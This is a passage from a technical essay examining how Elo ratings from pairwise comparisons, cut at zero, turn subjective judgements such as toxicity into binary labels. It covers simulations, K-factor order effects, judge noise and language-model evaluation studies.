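Narimanzadeh and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They concede that the fixed sum "might at first glance appear a weakness", but argue that it suits their goal of labelling items by the population average. Toxicity and controversy are subjective, so no one could use an instrument to show that the public is wrong about them. If the truth about a comment is how people perceive it, it makes sense to estimate the average perception.

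This is a reasonable defence of the ratings, but a weaker defence of the cut-off. Averaging people's judgements gives each comment its score, but the cut-off is the average score of the comments in the pool. A researcher can believe that a comment is exactly as toxic as the average person finds it and still think that every comment in the pool is harmless.

Their simulation assumes there is no such gap, because it sets the judges' average threshold equal to the items' average true rating. A typical judge therefore starts saying "toxic" at the pool's average. The simulation also defines an item's correct label by whether its true rating is above zero, so it can't test what would happen if people drew the line somewhere else.

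If the typical threshold were instead one standard deviation above the pool's average, about 81 of the 512 items in the simulation would be truly positive. The zero cut-off would label about 256 positive, so about two-thirds of the positive labels would be wrong even with perfect ratings.

The defence works when the question is relative. If moderators have time to read half of the reported comments, they may want the worse half, and it doesn't matter whether the comments just above the line deserve to be called toxic. A researcher can also truthfully say that a conversation is "more controversial than the average of these 41". If the pool is a random sample of all conversations about the climate, the comparison extends to all of them, apart from sampling error. To call a conversation simply "controversial", the researcher needs evidence that people start using the word at about the pool's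 average.

The population's average perception can also be the wrong target for the scores themselves. Narimanzadeh and colleagues discuss judges who treat the mention of a racial group or LGBTQ people as a sign of toxicity. Researchers may want to exclude this prejudice, but if it is common enough, it becomes part of the average.

With a zero cut-off, the judges' prejudice also affects comments that mention no group. Suppose 20 of 100 comments mention a group, and prejudice makes those 20 seem 50 points more toxic. This raises the average perceived toxicity by 10 points, so after the ratings are centred on zero, the 20 comments are 40 points too high and the other 80 are 10 points too low. A rude comment that should have been rated +5 would be rated −5 and labelled harmless.

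### When there really are two kinds of item

The rule is most likely to work if the pool contains two distinct kinds of item with nothing in between. Vojnović and Yun analyse such a pool, in which half the items have a strength of +*b* and the other half −*b*. The researcher ranks the items by number of wins and assigns the top half to the high class. Zero is the mean strength in this pool and lies between the two classes, so the correct labels match the signs of the true strengths.

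Vojnović and Yun prove how many comparisons are enough for this method to classify every item correctly. For randomly drawn pairs in the Bradley–Terry model, with *n* items and a permitted probability δ of making any error, the number is

(64 / *b*²) × *n* × (ln *n* + ln(1/δ))

The proof requires *b* to be at most about 2.6, or 450 Elo points. This is a limitation of the proof, since classes that are further apart are easier to separate.

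If 50 toxic comments have Elo ratings of +100 and 50 harmless ones have ratings of −100, a toxic comment beats a harmless one 76% of the time. According to the formula, getting all 100 labels right with 95% probability requires about 147,000 comparisons. Judges would have to compare each of the 4,950 possible pairs about 30 times.

The true requirement is much lower, about 7,500 comparisons by a rough calculation with a normal curve. Vojnović and Yun also prove a minimum that applies to any method when the classes are close together, and its formula is the same except that 1/62 replaces 64. The two constants differ by a factor of almost 4,000, so the theorem is more useful for estimating how the requirement grows than for estimating its size. Halving the gap between the classes quadruples the number of comparisons. Going from 100 comments to 1,000 raises the number per comment by only about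 30%.

The theorem's method also relies on knowing that the classes are equal in size. If only 20 of the 100 comments were toxic, putting the top half in the high class would mislabel 30 harmless ones.

The zero cut-off works better here. With the same gap of 200 points, the 20 toxic comments would be at +160 and the 80 harmless ones at −40. If there are exactly two levels and the ratings are accurate, the mean falls between them whatever their proportions. This is the best argument for using the mean instead of the median.

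But the rarer toxicity is, the closer the harmless comments are to the cut-off. Suppose the estimated ratings scatter around the true ones with a standard deviation of 40 points. With 20 toxic comments in the pool, about 13 of the 80 harmless ones would be rated above zero by chance. With only five, the harmless comments would be centred on −10, and about 38 of the 95 would be rated above zero. The researcher would then label about 43 comments toxic, although only five of them are.

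Few subjective qualities come in two levels. The simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues assumes that true ratings follow a single bell curve, so items are most crowded at zero, where the rule divides them. About 38% of the items, or 196 of the 512, have true ratings within half a standard deviation of zero. Half a standard deviation is also the smallest difference a judge can detect in the simulation's standard settings, so a judge who perceived those items accurately would judge each of them equal to the average item.

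## Elo labels compared with labels from direct votes

Narimanzadeh and colleagues built their simulation to compare the zero cut-off with an ordinary majority vote, and it is their main evidence that Elo labels are better. They also ran a study with real people but asked them only for comparisons, so their case against voting depends on simulated judges.

### How the simulation works

The simulation has 512 items and 100 judges. Each item has a true rating drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is truly positive if that rating is above 0. In the standard settings, a judge's perceived rating of an item differs from the true one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each judge perceives a given item the same way every time.

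For the majority vote, three random judges look at each item. Each votes yes if the rating they perceive is above their personal threshold. The thresholds average 0, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. This takes 1,536 votes.

For the comparisons, the program picks random pairs and gives each pair to one judge, who chooses the item with the higher perceived rating or declares a tie if the two perceived ratings differ by less than 0.5. The program then uses the zero cut-off to turn the Elo ratings into labels.

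The researchers changed one setting at a time, averaged 25 runs, and scored both sets of labels by *F1*:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct positive labels, FP the number of wrong positive labels, and FN the number of truly positive items that the method missed. Suppose 256 items are truly positive, and a method finds 220 of them but also labels 36 others positive. Its F1 is 440 / (440 + 36 + 36), or 0.86. By a rough calculation, three votes per item score about the same in the standard settings. A perfect score is 1, but when half the items are truly positive, labelling everything positive scores 0.67.

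### When comparisons win and when they tie

Elo labels improved relative to direct votes as the judges' thresholds became more varied, as expected from the threshold argument. When judges made larger errors in perceiving the items, or when some judges answered at random (up to 90% of the panel in some runs), the two methods tied if there were as many comparisons as votes. In those cases, Elo labels did better only when there were more comparisons than votes.

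Judges who could not tell similar items apart had a less obvious effect. Some of this helped. The Elo labels improved until judges called items level at distances of up to 0.8, and then got worse. Narimanzadeh and colleagues explain that a "level" answer pulls two ratings together, which is useful information if the items really are close. In the standard settings, about a quarter of random pairs would end level. At 0.8 the share is about 39%, and at 2.0 it is about 79%, so most answers say little about which item is higher. (The paper illustrates the last case with items at the 3rd and 97th percentiles, but those are 3.8 standard deviations apart. A distance of 2 separates the 16th percentile from the 84th.)

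The lead from adding comparisons is hard to interpret, because in most of these tests the researchers kept the votes at three per item. At the extreme, they compared labels from about 18,400 comparisons with labels from 1,536 votes. Anyone who can pay for twelve times as many comparisons can also pay for more votes, although the researchers argue that collecting more votes per item, the only way majority voting can use more resources, "does not scale well". In the standard settings, going from three votes to thirteen would raise the F1 of the majority vote from about 0.86 to about 0.92.

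Narimanzadeh and colleagues ran one test with up to thirteen votes per item. Comparisons still did better than direct votes for the same number of tasks, though by a slightly smaller margin. The judges' thresholds varied more in that test than in the standard settings, which favours comparisons. The researchers report no such test for judges who answer at random or for larger errors in perception.

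### A feature that should not count

In another test, about half the items had an extra feature that the judges should have ignored, such as something in the author's profile picture. Judges marked those items down by 0.78 on average. The researchers measured bias as the average difference between predicted and true labels among the items with the feature. Both methods produced biased labels, but the Elo labels were less biased. Narimanzadeh and colleagues suspect that majority voting inflates bias because it discards the minority's votes.

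The zero cut-off could produce much of this difference by itself, because the prejudice also lowers the pool's average, here by 0.39. On the Elo route, items with the feature end up 0.39 too low and the others 0.39 too high, while the voters' thresholds stay where they were. If the judges made no other errors and both methods had unlimited answers, the share of positive labels would be roughly:

| | Truly positive | Majority vote | Zero cut-off |
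|---|---|---|---|
| Items with the feature | 50% | 22% | 35% |
| Items without the feature | 50% | 50% | 65% |

The zero cut-off looks better on the researchers' measure because that measure covers only the top row. It does not help a researcher who wants the two groups treated equally, since the gap between them is 28 percentage points with votes and 30 with Elo. If the label is "toxic", the Elo route labels fewer comments with the feature toxic than the votes' true standard would, but it labels too many of the other comments toxic.

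### Three zeros in the same place

The simulation has a more basic limit. The true cut-off, the judges' average threshold and the pool's mean are all zero, so with enough good comparisons the zero rule can't fail. If the true cut-off and the average threshold moved above the pool's mean together, and the other standard settings stayed the same, the approximate scores would be:

| Average threshold, in standard deviations above the pool's mean | Truly positive items | F1 of three votes | F1 of perfect ratings cut at zero |
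|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 158 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The last column assumes unlimited comparisons and no errors in the ratings, but three noisy votes per item still do better once the threshold is about 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. The votes are less precise, but they change with the judges' threshold, while the cut-off is fixed at zero. The simulation therefore supports using comparisons to rank items when judges have different thresholds, but not to get better labels in every pool.

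### The Twitter study

Narimanzadeh and colleagues used their experiment with 41 climate conversations to find out how many comparisons the method needs. They collected two answers for every pair, 1,640 in total, and paid 20 cents for each answer. No worker could give more than 50 answers, so at least 33 people took part.

The researchers computed ratings from all the answers and treated them as ground truth, so a conversation counted as controversial if its rating was above the median. They then drew random samples of the answers, computed new ratings and labels from each sample, and measured how well the new labels matched those from the full set. They repeated this with subsets of 25, 30, 35 and 40 conversations, and ran simulations with pools of 2,048 to 32,768 items.

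A larger pool needs more comparisons to reach the same F1. The researchers found that the curves for different pool sizes coincided when they divided the number of comparisons by N log N, where N is the number of items. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows more slowly than the number of possible pairs, which grows roughly as N². The researchers estimate that 1,000 conversations would need close to 16,000 comparisons for an F1 of 0.8. By the same formula, 10,000 conversations, which have about 50 million possible pairs, would need about 213,000 comparisons, or 21 per conversation instead of 16.

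Elo labelling still takes much more work than voting. Three votes on each of 1,000 conversations would take 3,000 answers, but the study collected no votes, so nobody knows what F1 they would reach.

The Twitter data are weak evidence for N log N. Between 25 and 40 conversations, log N grows by only about 15%, so the curves would look much the same if the requirement were proportional to N. The larger simulated pools are a better test, and theory supports the same conclusion. For random pairs drawn from the whole pool, Olesker-Taylor proves that the number of comparisons per item needed for a given average error in the ratings grows no faster than a power of log N. The proof assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it applies to ratings, not labels. Vojnović and Yun's theorem about pools with two classes also contains the factor N log N.

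The larger problem is that each sample of answers comes from the same set that produced the "true" labels. Even if all the workers had tossed coins, larger samples would tend to agree better with the full set because they would contain more of it. An F1 of 0.8 therefore means that a sample reproduces most of the labels that the full set would have given. Researchers can use this to plan a budget, but not to learn whether people would call any of the conversations controversial.

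Narimanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a survey large enough to benchmark the labelling methods is "beyond the scale of our current study", so they used the real-world experiment to study scaling. They also say that they assumed opinions cluster around a single value, that they have no mathematical proof of N log N, and that they tested the sources of disagreement separately although real judges combine them. They call for more work with real data. They don't include the three zeros in their list of limitations, though they state each one when they describe the simulation.

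### The zero cut-off against expert labels

Haak and Schaer come closer to a real test of the cut-off. They compared the labels it produced with labels that trained experts had given to 3,673 sentences from news articles, although their judges were language models. When GPT-5-mini judged each sentence separately, it agreed with the experts on 78.0%. They also had the model rank sentences in lists of ten, from most to least biased, and treated each list as a set of pairwise results. Labels from Elo ratings with a cut-off at the starting value agreed with the experts on 77.9% of sentences, and labels from a batch fit with a cut-off at zero agreed on 80.3%.

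So the cut-off worked about as well as direct questions, and the batch fit did slightly better. But the dataset suited the cut-off unusually well. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024) reports 1,810 biased and 1,863 unbiased sentences, after the removal of those on which the annotators could not agree. A rule that tends to label about half the pool positive has an advantage when 49% of the pool is positive. Removing the disputed sentences probably also took out many borderline cases.

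The same paper describes another dataset, BASIL, in which annotators labelled 1,727 of 7,984 sentences biased, or 22%. If ratings ranked those sentences perfectly and half of them scored above zero, only 43% of the positive labels would be right. Haak and Schaer suggest tuning the threshold in future work. They add that yes-or-no detection doesn't make full use of comparisons, and that more capable language models can do this kind of detection more efficiently by other means.

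### Comparisons and rating scales

Judgements of strength, unlike those of toxicity, can be checked against a physical measure. In *Why rate when you could compare?*, Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018) used photographs of 82 men whose grip strength they had measured. In a laboratory, 56 students rated each man's strength from 1 to 7, and also chose the stronger man in a series of pairs. The researchers averaged the Elo ratings over 100 random orders, and these correlated with the average scale ratings at 0.96. The scale ratings correlated with grip strength at 0.40, and the Elo ratings at 0.44. When 96 people did the same tasks online, these last two correlations were 0.38 and 0.43.

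Elo ratings from half the students tracked grip strength about as well as scale ratings from all of them, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.40. Clark and colleagues suggest that researchers may need only half as many participants if they use comparisons. Half the students did as well partly because each student saw every man twice in the comparisons but only once on the rating scale. Half the students therefore saw each photograph as many times when comparing as the full group did when rating. They still gave only half as many answers, so the comparisons did reduce the work.

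The students also decided faster, taking 636 milliseconds per comparison and 996 per rating. Timing began only after they had looked at the photographs for two seconds. For comments or Twitter conversations, most of the work is reading, and a judge has to read two texts for each comparison.

Two other studies also found comparisons more consistent than direct scores. In an experiment with eight people, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found that judges were faster and agreed more when they compared how well captions fitted images than when they scored the fit directly. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that when one expert was removed from the panel, the pairwise ranking of images had an average correlation of 0.975 with the full panel's ranking, compared with 0.953 for scores of single images. Like the Twitter study,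 this measures how stable a method's results are, and judges can agree on the order of images without agreeing on how high an image must rank to count as "beautiful".

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) checks AI judges against human ratings of 4,897 records. On one measure, GPT-5.4 ordered pairs of records as the human ratings did 70.1% of the time when it compared records, and 68.3% when it scored them one at a time. Across the measures, using comparisons raised a single model's agreement with the human ratings by anywhere from almost nothing to about four percentage points.

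None of these results establishes how closely yes-or-no labels would agree, and even a correlation of 0.96 leaves room for disagreement. If the Elo ratings and the scale ratings of the 82 men both followed bell curves, and a researcher cut each at its mean, about 9% of the labels would differ, or roughly seven men.

Clark and colleagues' pool also happened to suit a cut-off at zero. The students rated the men 3.97 on average, on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so the average man was about midway between weak and strong.

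### Why good rankings of AI models do not settle the question

The strongest recent evidence for pairwise judgements comes from tests of AI models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had 10 to 27 models answer each of five sets of questions with known answers. They showed pairs of the models' answers to an AI judge without telling it the correct answer. They then estimated each model's strength from the judge's choices with a Bradley–Terry batch fit, and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

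On four of the five sets, the two rankings disagreed about only 6–9% of the pairs of models. This is impressive because in almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose on correctness. Its choices in those cases still carried information. For example, it tended to reject answers that kept repeating themselves after they had finished, and models that did this also tended to be less accurate. Elo ratings updated after each comparison matched accuracy less well than the batch fit, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

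Remeli and Hardt also asked judges directly whether each answer was correct. With the two stronger judges, this method did as well as comparisons or slightly better on average. Comparisons helped most when the judge knew little about the subject. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the model gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% correctly. It put 38% of the pairs of models in the wrong order when it judged answers directly, but only 20% when it compared them. The same pattern held for three of the four weak judges they tested.

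This supports the idea that a judge who is bad at absolute verdicts can still make useful comparisons. But it applies only partly to labels for single comments. Each model in the study was in roughly 1,000 to 18,000 comparisons, spread over many questions, so a judge's odd reaction to one answer mostly averages out. In the plan for 1,000 Twitter conversations, each conversation would appear in about 32 comparisons, always with the same text. If judges overreact to a particular word in a comment, they will do so in every one of those comparisons.

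Remeli and Hardt also left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. When they put these back for one set of questions, the rank correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. A few swaps between nearly equal models have little effect on a ranking, but they change binary labels if they cross the cut-off.

They also note that if every model fails a task, one of them still comes first, so the ranking "does not detect collective incompetence". This is the limit that matters most for the zero cut-off. One of their direct judges produced a good ranking from bad labels. On SimpleQA, gemma-3-27b-it called 91.3% of the attempted answers correct, although even the three best models were right only 45–54% of the time, so most of its verdicts on wrong answers must have been mistaken. Yet it marked the weaker models wrong more often than the stronger ones, and its ranking had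 a correlation of 0.67 with the true one, better than the ranking from its own comparisons.

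## How the order of comparisons changes the labels

In the earlier example with three comments, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, and B finished at +0.7 with the label "toxic". If the researcher enters the first two results in the opposite order, still with a K of 32, B finishes at −0.7:

| Comparison | Winner's expected score | Points gained and lost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
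| B beats C | 0.500 | 16.0 | 0 | +16.0 | −16.0 |
| A beats B | 0.477 | 16.7 | +16.7 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| A beats C | 0.547 | 14.5 | +31.2 | −0.7 | −30.5 |

No judge has changed an answer, but B is now "not toxic". The three results can come in six orders. B ends above zero in the three orders where it loses before it wins, and below zero in the other three. Its second result always moves its rating slightly further than its first, because the earlier updates have made that result a little less expected. The researcher may not have chosen the order, which may only reflect when each judge logged in or how a program sorted the file.

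### Why more comparisons do not settle it

As long as K stays constant, the last comparison can move a rating as far after three thousand comparisons as after three, so collecting more comparisons does not rule out flips like the 0.7-point one. Between evenly matched items at K = 32, the last comparison moves each rating by 16 points, so an item at +10 can lose its label because of that one comparison.

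Meanwhile, early comparisons lose influence on the rating. Suppose a comment's rating is 20 points too high. Its expected score is then also too high, so it gains slightly less from each win and loses slightly more from each loss. Against evenly matched opponents at K = 32, this removes about 4.6% of the error per comparison on average. A little over a third of the error remains after 22 comparisons, and less than a tenth after 50. The effect of any single early win shrinks at the same rate.

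In the Twitter experiment by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, each conversation appeared in 80 comparisons. Calculating Elo ratings in one pass through those comparisons, in the order they arrived and with K = 32, would give a conversation's first result about a fortieth of the weight of its last. If the last few workers had unusual ideas about what counts as disagreement, the labels would mostly reflect those ideas.

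With a constant K, Elo ratings favour language models that do well in later comparisons. *HumorRank* (2026), a tournament that ranks language models by how funny their jokes are, calls this problem "late-winner bias". Boubdir and colleagues suggest the opposite, that a model which does well on the first few prompts may keep an advantage.

### How far a settled rating fluctuates

Two opposing effects determine the size of the fluctuation. Let s be 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and let p be the true chance that an item wins a given comparison.

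1. The result of a comparison is partly luck. The variance of the result is p(1 − p), so each update adds K²p(1 − p) to the variance of the item's rating.
2. Each update also pulls the rating back towards its true value. If the rating is e points too high, the expected score is too high by about e × p(1 − p)/s, so the item loses a fraction Kp(1 − p)/s of its error on average. Shrinking an error by a small fraction shrinks its variance by twice that fraction.
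3. The rating settles when the two effects cancel. If V is the variance at that point, then 2V × Kp(1 − p)/s = K²p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) drops out, which leaves V = Ks/2. The standard deviation is therefore

√(K × 400 / (2 ln 10))

This comes to about 53 points at K = 32 and 19 points at K = 4.

The derivation assumes that K is small compared with the scale of the ratings, and that each comparison is a new one between randomly chosen items, with answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the pool is large enough for an item's error to be almost independent of its opponent's. In a pool of n items, the variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n because the errors must sum to zero.

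*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives the same formula and checks it on 30 simulated players. With K averaging 20, the formula predicted a variance of 1,740 and the simulation produced 1,762. With K at 60, the figures were 5,220 and 5,807, so the formula somewhat underestimates the variance when the steps are large.

Other mathematicians have studied Elo as a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that the probability distribution of the ratings converges, although the ratings themselves do not settle at fixed values. They also show that, for small K, the average distance between a rating and the truth shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K. Olesker-Taylor finds a compatible upper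 limit on the variance, proportional to the step size, for a version of Elo that caps the ratings.

Cortez and Tossounian also prove that if either item can win any comparison, the ratings can reach any combination of values that adds up to zero. So if the comparisons went on forever, even the death threat would at some point have a negative rating, though perhaps not for a very long time. The average rating is also slightly wrong. In their two-player simulations it was too far from zero, whether positive or negative, but this error would not change its sign.

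For a comment whose true rating is +50, the formula and a normal curve give these chances of a negative label:

| K | Standard deviation of a settled rating | Chance of a negative label | Comparisons per item to cover about 63% of the distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 0.4% | 174 |
| 16 | 37 | 9% | 43 |
| 32 | 53 | 17% | 22 |
| 100 | 93 | 30% | 7 |

The last row is the default in Neumann's package.

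If 1,000 comments have true ratings on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, about 82 would have the wrong label at any moment at K = 32, and about 30 at K = 4. More comparisons would not reduce either number. At K = 32, a settled rating is about as precise as a batch fit to 43 comparisons per item, even after thousands of comparisons.

### The price of a small K

A K of 4 or less seems best from the table, but the last column shows that ratings need more comparisons to settle when K is lower. Every item starts on the cut-off and has to move away from it. Szczecinski gives the time constant of this movement as 4s/K comparisons per item, after which a rating has covered about 63% of the distance to its true value. As a rule of thumb, ratings have settled after two or three time constants, which is about 350 to 520 comparisons per item at K = 4.

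Few labelling projects collect that many comparisons. In the plan for 1,000 Twitter conversations, each conversation would have only about 32. By a rough calculation, a conversation with a true rating of +50 would reach +38 on average at K = 32, but only +8 at K = 4. The random part of its rating would also be smaller at K = 4, about 10 points instead of 51. These two effects nearly cancel, so the chance of a negative label is about 23% at K = 32 and 21% at K = 4.

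The 0.4% figure therefore applies only to a project with hundreds of comparisons per item. With 32 per item, most of the risk comes from having so few answers, and neither changing K nor making repeated passes over the same answers can remove that risk.

Elo ratings can also move too slowly outside the laboratory. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, which uses a version of Elo, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged.

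### The 2023 warning about language models

Boubdir and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023, when researchers were starting to use running Elo ratings for language models. They pointed out that a finished model, like a comment, does not change, so the order of its comparisons carries no information about it.

Researchers simulated 1,000 results between two models, A and B, with A's chance of winning set at 51%, 55%, 60% or more. They then shuffled the same results up to 10,000 times, starting both models at a rating of 1400 each time, and tried K values of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. When the models were nearly equal, a single ordering often put the weaker one ahead, especially at a high K. Averaging the ratings over 100 orderings made them much steadier, and using more than 100 helped little.

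They describe the ratings as highly stable once A wins at least 60% of the time. That seems too strong for a single ordering. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 70 points. With only two models, one gains whatever the other loses, so the gap between them fluctuates more than either rating. At K = 32, the gap has a standard deviation of about 75 points, and A would finish behind B in roughly one ordering in six.

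Boubdir and colleagues also tested the ratings on human judgements. In their 2023 preprint, people compared answers to 400 prompts from models in the Flan and Dolly families. Flan-T5-XXL won 64% of its comparisons with the smaller Flan-T5-XL and stayed ahead across the settings. Dolly-v2-7b won 51% against Dolly-v2-12b, and their ranking depended on K and on how the comparisons were shuffled. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2024, the researchers replaced these data with Chatbot Arena votes on GPT-4 and Claude models and found the same pattern.

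All these models are now obsolete, but the arithmetic still holds. The Dolly result comes from at most 400 judgements, so a split of 51 to 49 could easily be due to chance, and nobody knows which model people really preferred. Averaging over orderings recovers which model won more often in the sample, but that may not be the model people prefer in general.

### Failures of "transitivity" that came from K

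Boubdir and colleagues also report that Elo can violate transitivity, the principle that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. They generated results from fixed chances of winning for A against B and for B against C, and never compared A with C, so the results could not form a circle. Any wrong order came from the way Elo processed consistent results.

In one scenario, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time. At K = 1, C was rated above B even after averaging over 100 orderings, at 1361 to 1343. At K = 16, the average ranked them correctly, with B at 1341 and C at 1333. The error arises because ratings move slowly at K = 1, with a time constant of about 695 comparisons per item. B loses points directly to A, whereas C loses points only because it keeps winning about half its comparisons with B while B's rating drops. C's rating had not fallen far enough when the simulation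 ended. Shuffling can't correct this, because C's fall lags behind B's in nearly every ordering.

The wrong rankings at K = 16 come instead from how much the ratings vary with the order of comparisons. In another scenario, where A beats B 51% of the time, a single ordering left B 41 points ahead. Averaged over 100 orderings, A was 7 points ahead, as a 51% chance of winning implies. If the margins of error that Boubdir and colleagues give for these averages are standard errors, as they are in their charts, a single rating at K = 16 varied by about 27 to 33 points from one ordering to another. The formula gives 30 for a pool of three.

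So the experiment is good evidence that K and the order of comparisons affect the result, but it provides no evidence about whether human judgements are circular.

### Averaging, shrinking K or dropping the running update

The simplest remedy, which Boubdir and colleagues recommend, is to shuffle the comparisons at least 100 times, compute the ratings for each ordering and average them. At K = 32, this cuts the fluctuation due to order from about 53 points to about 5. In the three-comment example, B's average over all six orderings is exactly 0, the same as in the batch fit. Shuffling takes only computer time, but items very close to the cut-off can still cross it. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tried up to 1,000 orderings with K at 3 and 5. The ratings became steadier, but two of the language models still had unstable ranks.

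A researcher can also average an item's rating over a single run, by recording it after every comparison and ignoring the early ratings, which are still moving away from zero. Olesker-Taylor proves that these averages approach the true ratings if the researcher uses a smaller step when there are more comparisons.

The third option is to start with a large K and reduce it as the answers come in, so that the ratings move quickly at first and then settle. Both items in each comparison should have the same K, or the pool's average rating can drift away from zero.

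Once all the answers for a fixed set of comments are in, the batch fit avoids the problem. The running update is still useful when the researcher needs provisional ratings before the judges have finished. *HumorRank*, for example, uses temporary scores to decide which models to compare next and a batch fit for the final table.

*HumorRank* also tests the effect of order by reshuffling 10,800 comparisons between nine models ten times. The final Elo ratings had an average standard deviation of 29.5 points. The formula gives about 50 for a pool of nine at the stated K of 32, and it is unclear why the ratings varied less. *HumorRank* considers the effect small compared with the differences of more than 200 points between models. That is reasonable for telling the best model from the worst, but less so for assigning a label. GPT OSS 120B has a batch rating of 1015, only 15 points above the starting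 value. With fluctuations of about 30 points, a single ordering would put it below 1000 roughly three times in ten.

### Order effects in recent work

Many recent "Elo" scores come from a batch fit, so the order of comparisons can't affect them. These include the scores in *CodeClash* (2025), a contest between programs that AI models write. Other projects still use the running update and follow the advice to shuffle. In *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Braun and Forell (2026) have several language models compare summaries of researchers' expertise, and compute Elo ratings over multiple orderings. They advise treating items less than 50 points apart as practically tied. By that standard, any comment rated between −50 and +50 is practically tied with the average comment, but the zero cut-off still labels it.

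Order can also affect a published score in ways that shuffling comparisons would not reveal. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models' ratings on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model usually produces several attempts at each problem, and Codeforces penalises failed attempts before the first successful one. The study scored the same attempts twice, once with the successful attempt first and once with all the failures first. One model's rating for one contest changed by 394 points. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average change grew from 17 to 70 points as the number of attempts per problem rose from three to nine.

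The researchers placed each model in the contest's final standings and looked for the rating that would predict that place. This method involved no human judges, and K plays no role in the result. The study therefore shows that the order of events can still distort a score called "Elo", but it doesn't test the running update. The choice of contests had a larger effect than order, changing one model's rating by up to 1,122 points.

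## Disagreement and error among human judges

A batch fit removes the effect of order, but its ratings still depend on the quality of the judges' answers. Researchers often use "noise" to mean anything that makes those answers differ from one another or from the truth. Some of this noise averages out over many comparisons, but the rest remains however many answers the researcher collects, so a larger dataset can make a wrong label look more trustworthy.

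### Four things that "noise" can mean

Even careful judges sometimes misread a comment or click the wrong button. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) gives an idea of how often judges make mistakes, using students' short answers to a question with a known correct answer. Crowdworkers were right 73% of the time when they sorted the answers into categories and 86% of the time when they compared them, so about one comparison in seven was still wrong. They also agreed with each other more when comparing, scoring 0.80 rather than 0.66 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement.

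When judges compare closely matched comments, they make mistakes in both directions, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for this. These mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, but halving the random error in a rating takes four times as many comparisons.

Other judges barely read the texts. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reanalyses exercises in which judges compared 150 school essays. The original researchers had excluded one judge who agreed poorly with the others and averaged one second per judgement.

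Suppose a fraction *r* of all answers are coin tosses. A comment that should win with probability *p* then wins with probability (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*/2. If a fifth of the answers are coin tosses, a 90% chance of winning becomes 82%, and the gap between the two comments shrinks from 382 Elo points to 263. The comment that should win is still ahead, but the researcher needs more answers to detect the difference. For closely matched comments, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *r*)², which is 1.6 for *r* = 0.2 and 4 for *r* = 0.5. A judge who misunderstands the instructions and always picks the *less* toxic comment does twice as much damage as one who tosses a coin.

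More comparisons restore the order of the comments but not the size of the gaps between their ratings, and the distorted gaps can change a label in a lopsided pool. In the earlier pool of five comments, A was at +630, B at −30 and the other three at −200, so the zero cut-off labelled B "not toxic". If a tenth of all answers were coin tosses, a batch fit to unlimited comparisons would put A at about +389, B at +9 and the others at −133. B would become "toxic" because the coin tosses shrink A's large lead over the other three far more than B's small one.

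A bias that most judges share is more harmful. Suppose a comment's rating should be −20, but it contains a swear word that makes most judges see it as 60 points more toxic than it is. With more comparisons, its rating settles ever more closely around +40. The chance that it gets the wrong label depends on the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the rating:

| | Standard error of 60 points | Standard error of 15 points |
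|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 37% | 9% |
| Shared bias of 60 points | 75% | 99.6% |

Reducing the standard error from 60 points to 15 takes 16 times as many comparisons, or roughly 540 per comment instead of 34. The extra comparisons remove most of the risk of a wrong label unless the bias is present, in which case they make a wrong label almost certain.

Judges may also disagree about what the construct means. For example, some may go by rude words and others by hostility towards groups of people. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of how this mixture of judges answers, but a different mixture would produce different ratings.

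### The share of wrong labels

When the errors are random, the researcher can estimate how many labels they make wrong. The calculation requires the *reliability* of the ratings, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) defines true reliability as the squared correlation between the items' true and estimated ratings, which is equivalent here. An item's true rating is the one it would get from unlimited comparisons by the same kind of judges, and its label is wrong if the true and estimated ratings are on opposite sides of zero.

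Suppose the true ratings and the errors both follow bell curves centred on zero and are unrelated to each other.

1. Let *a* be the standard deviation of the true ratings and *b* that of the errors. An item's true rating is *aU* and its estimated rating is *aU* + *bV*, where *U* and *V* are independent draws from a standard normal curve.
2. Plot each item as a point with coordinates *U* and *V*. The cloud of points is equally dense in every direction from the centre.
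3. The true label changes at the line *U* = 0, and the estimated label changes at the line *aU* + *bV* = 0. Both lines pass through the centre.
4. The angle θ between the lines satisfies cos θ = *a*/√(*a*² + *b*²). Since the reliability is *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²), cos θ is the square root of the reliability.
5. The two labels differ in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge has an angle of θ, so together they contain 2θ/2π of the points.

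The share of wrong labels is therefore

arccos(√reliability) / π

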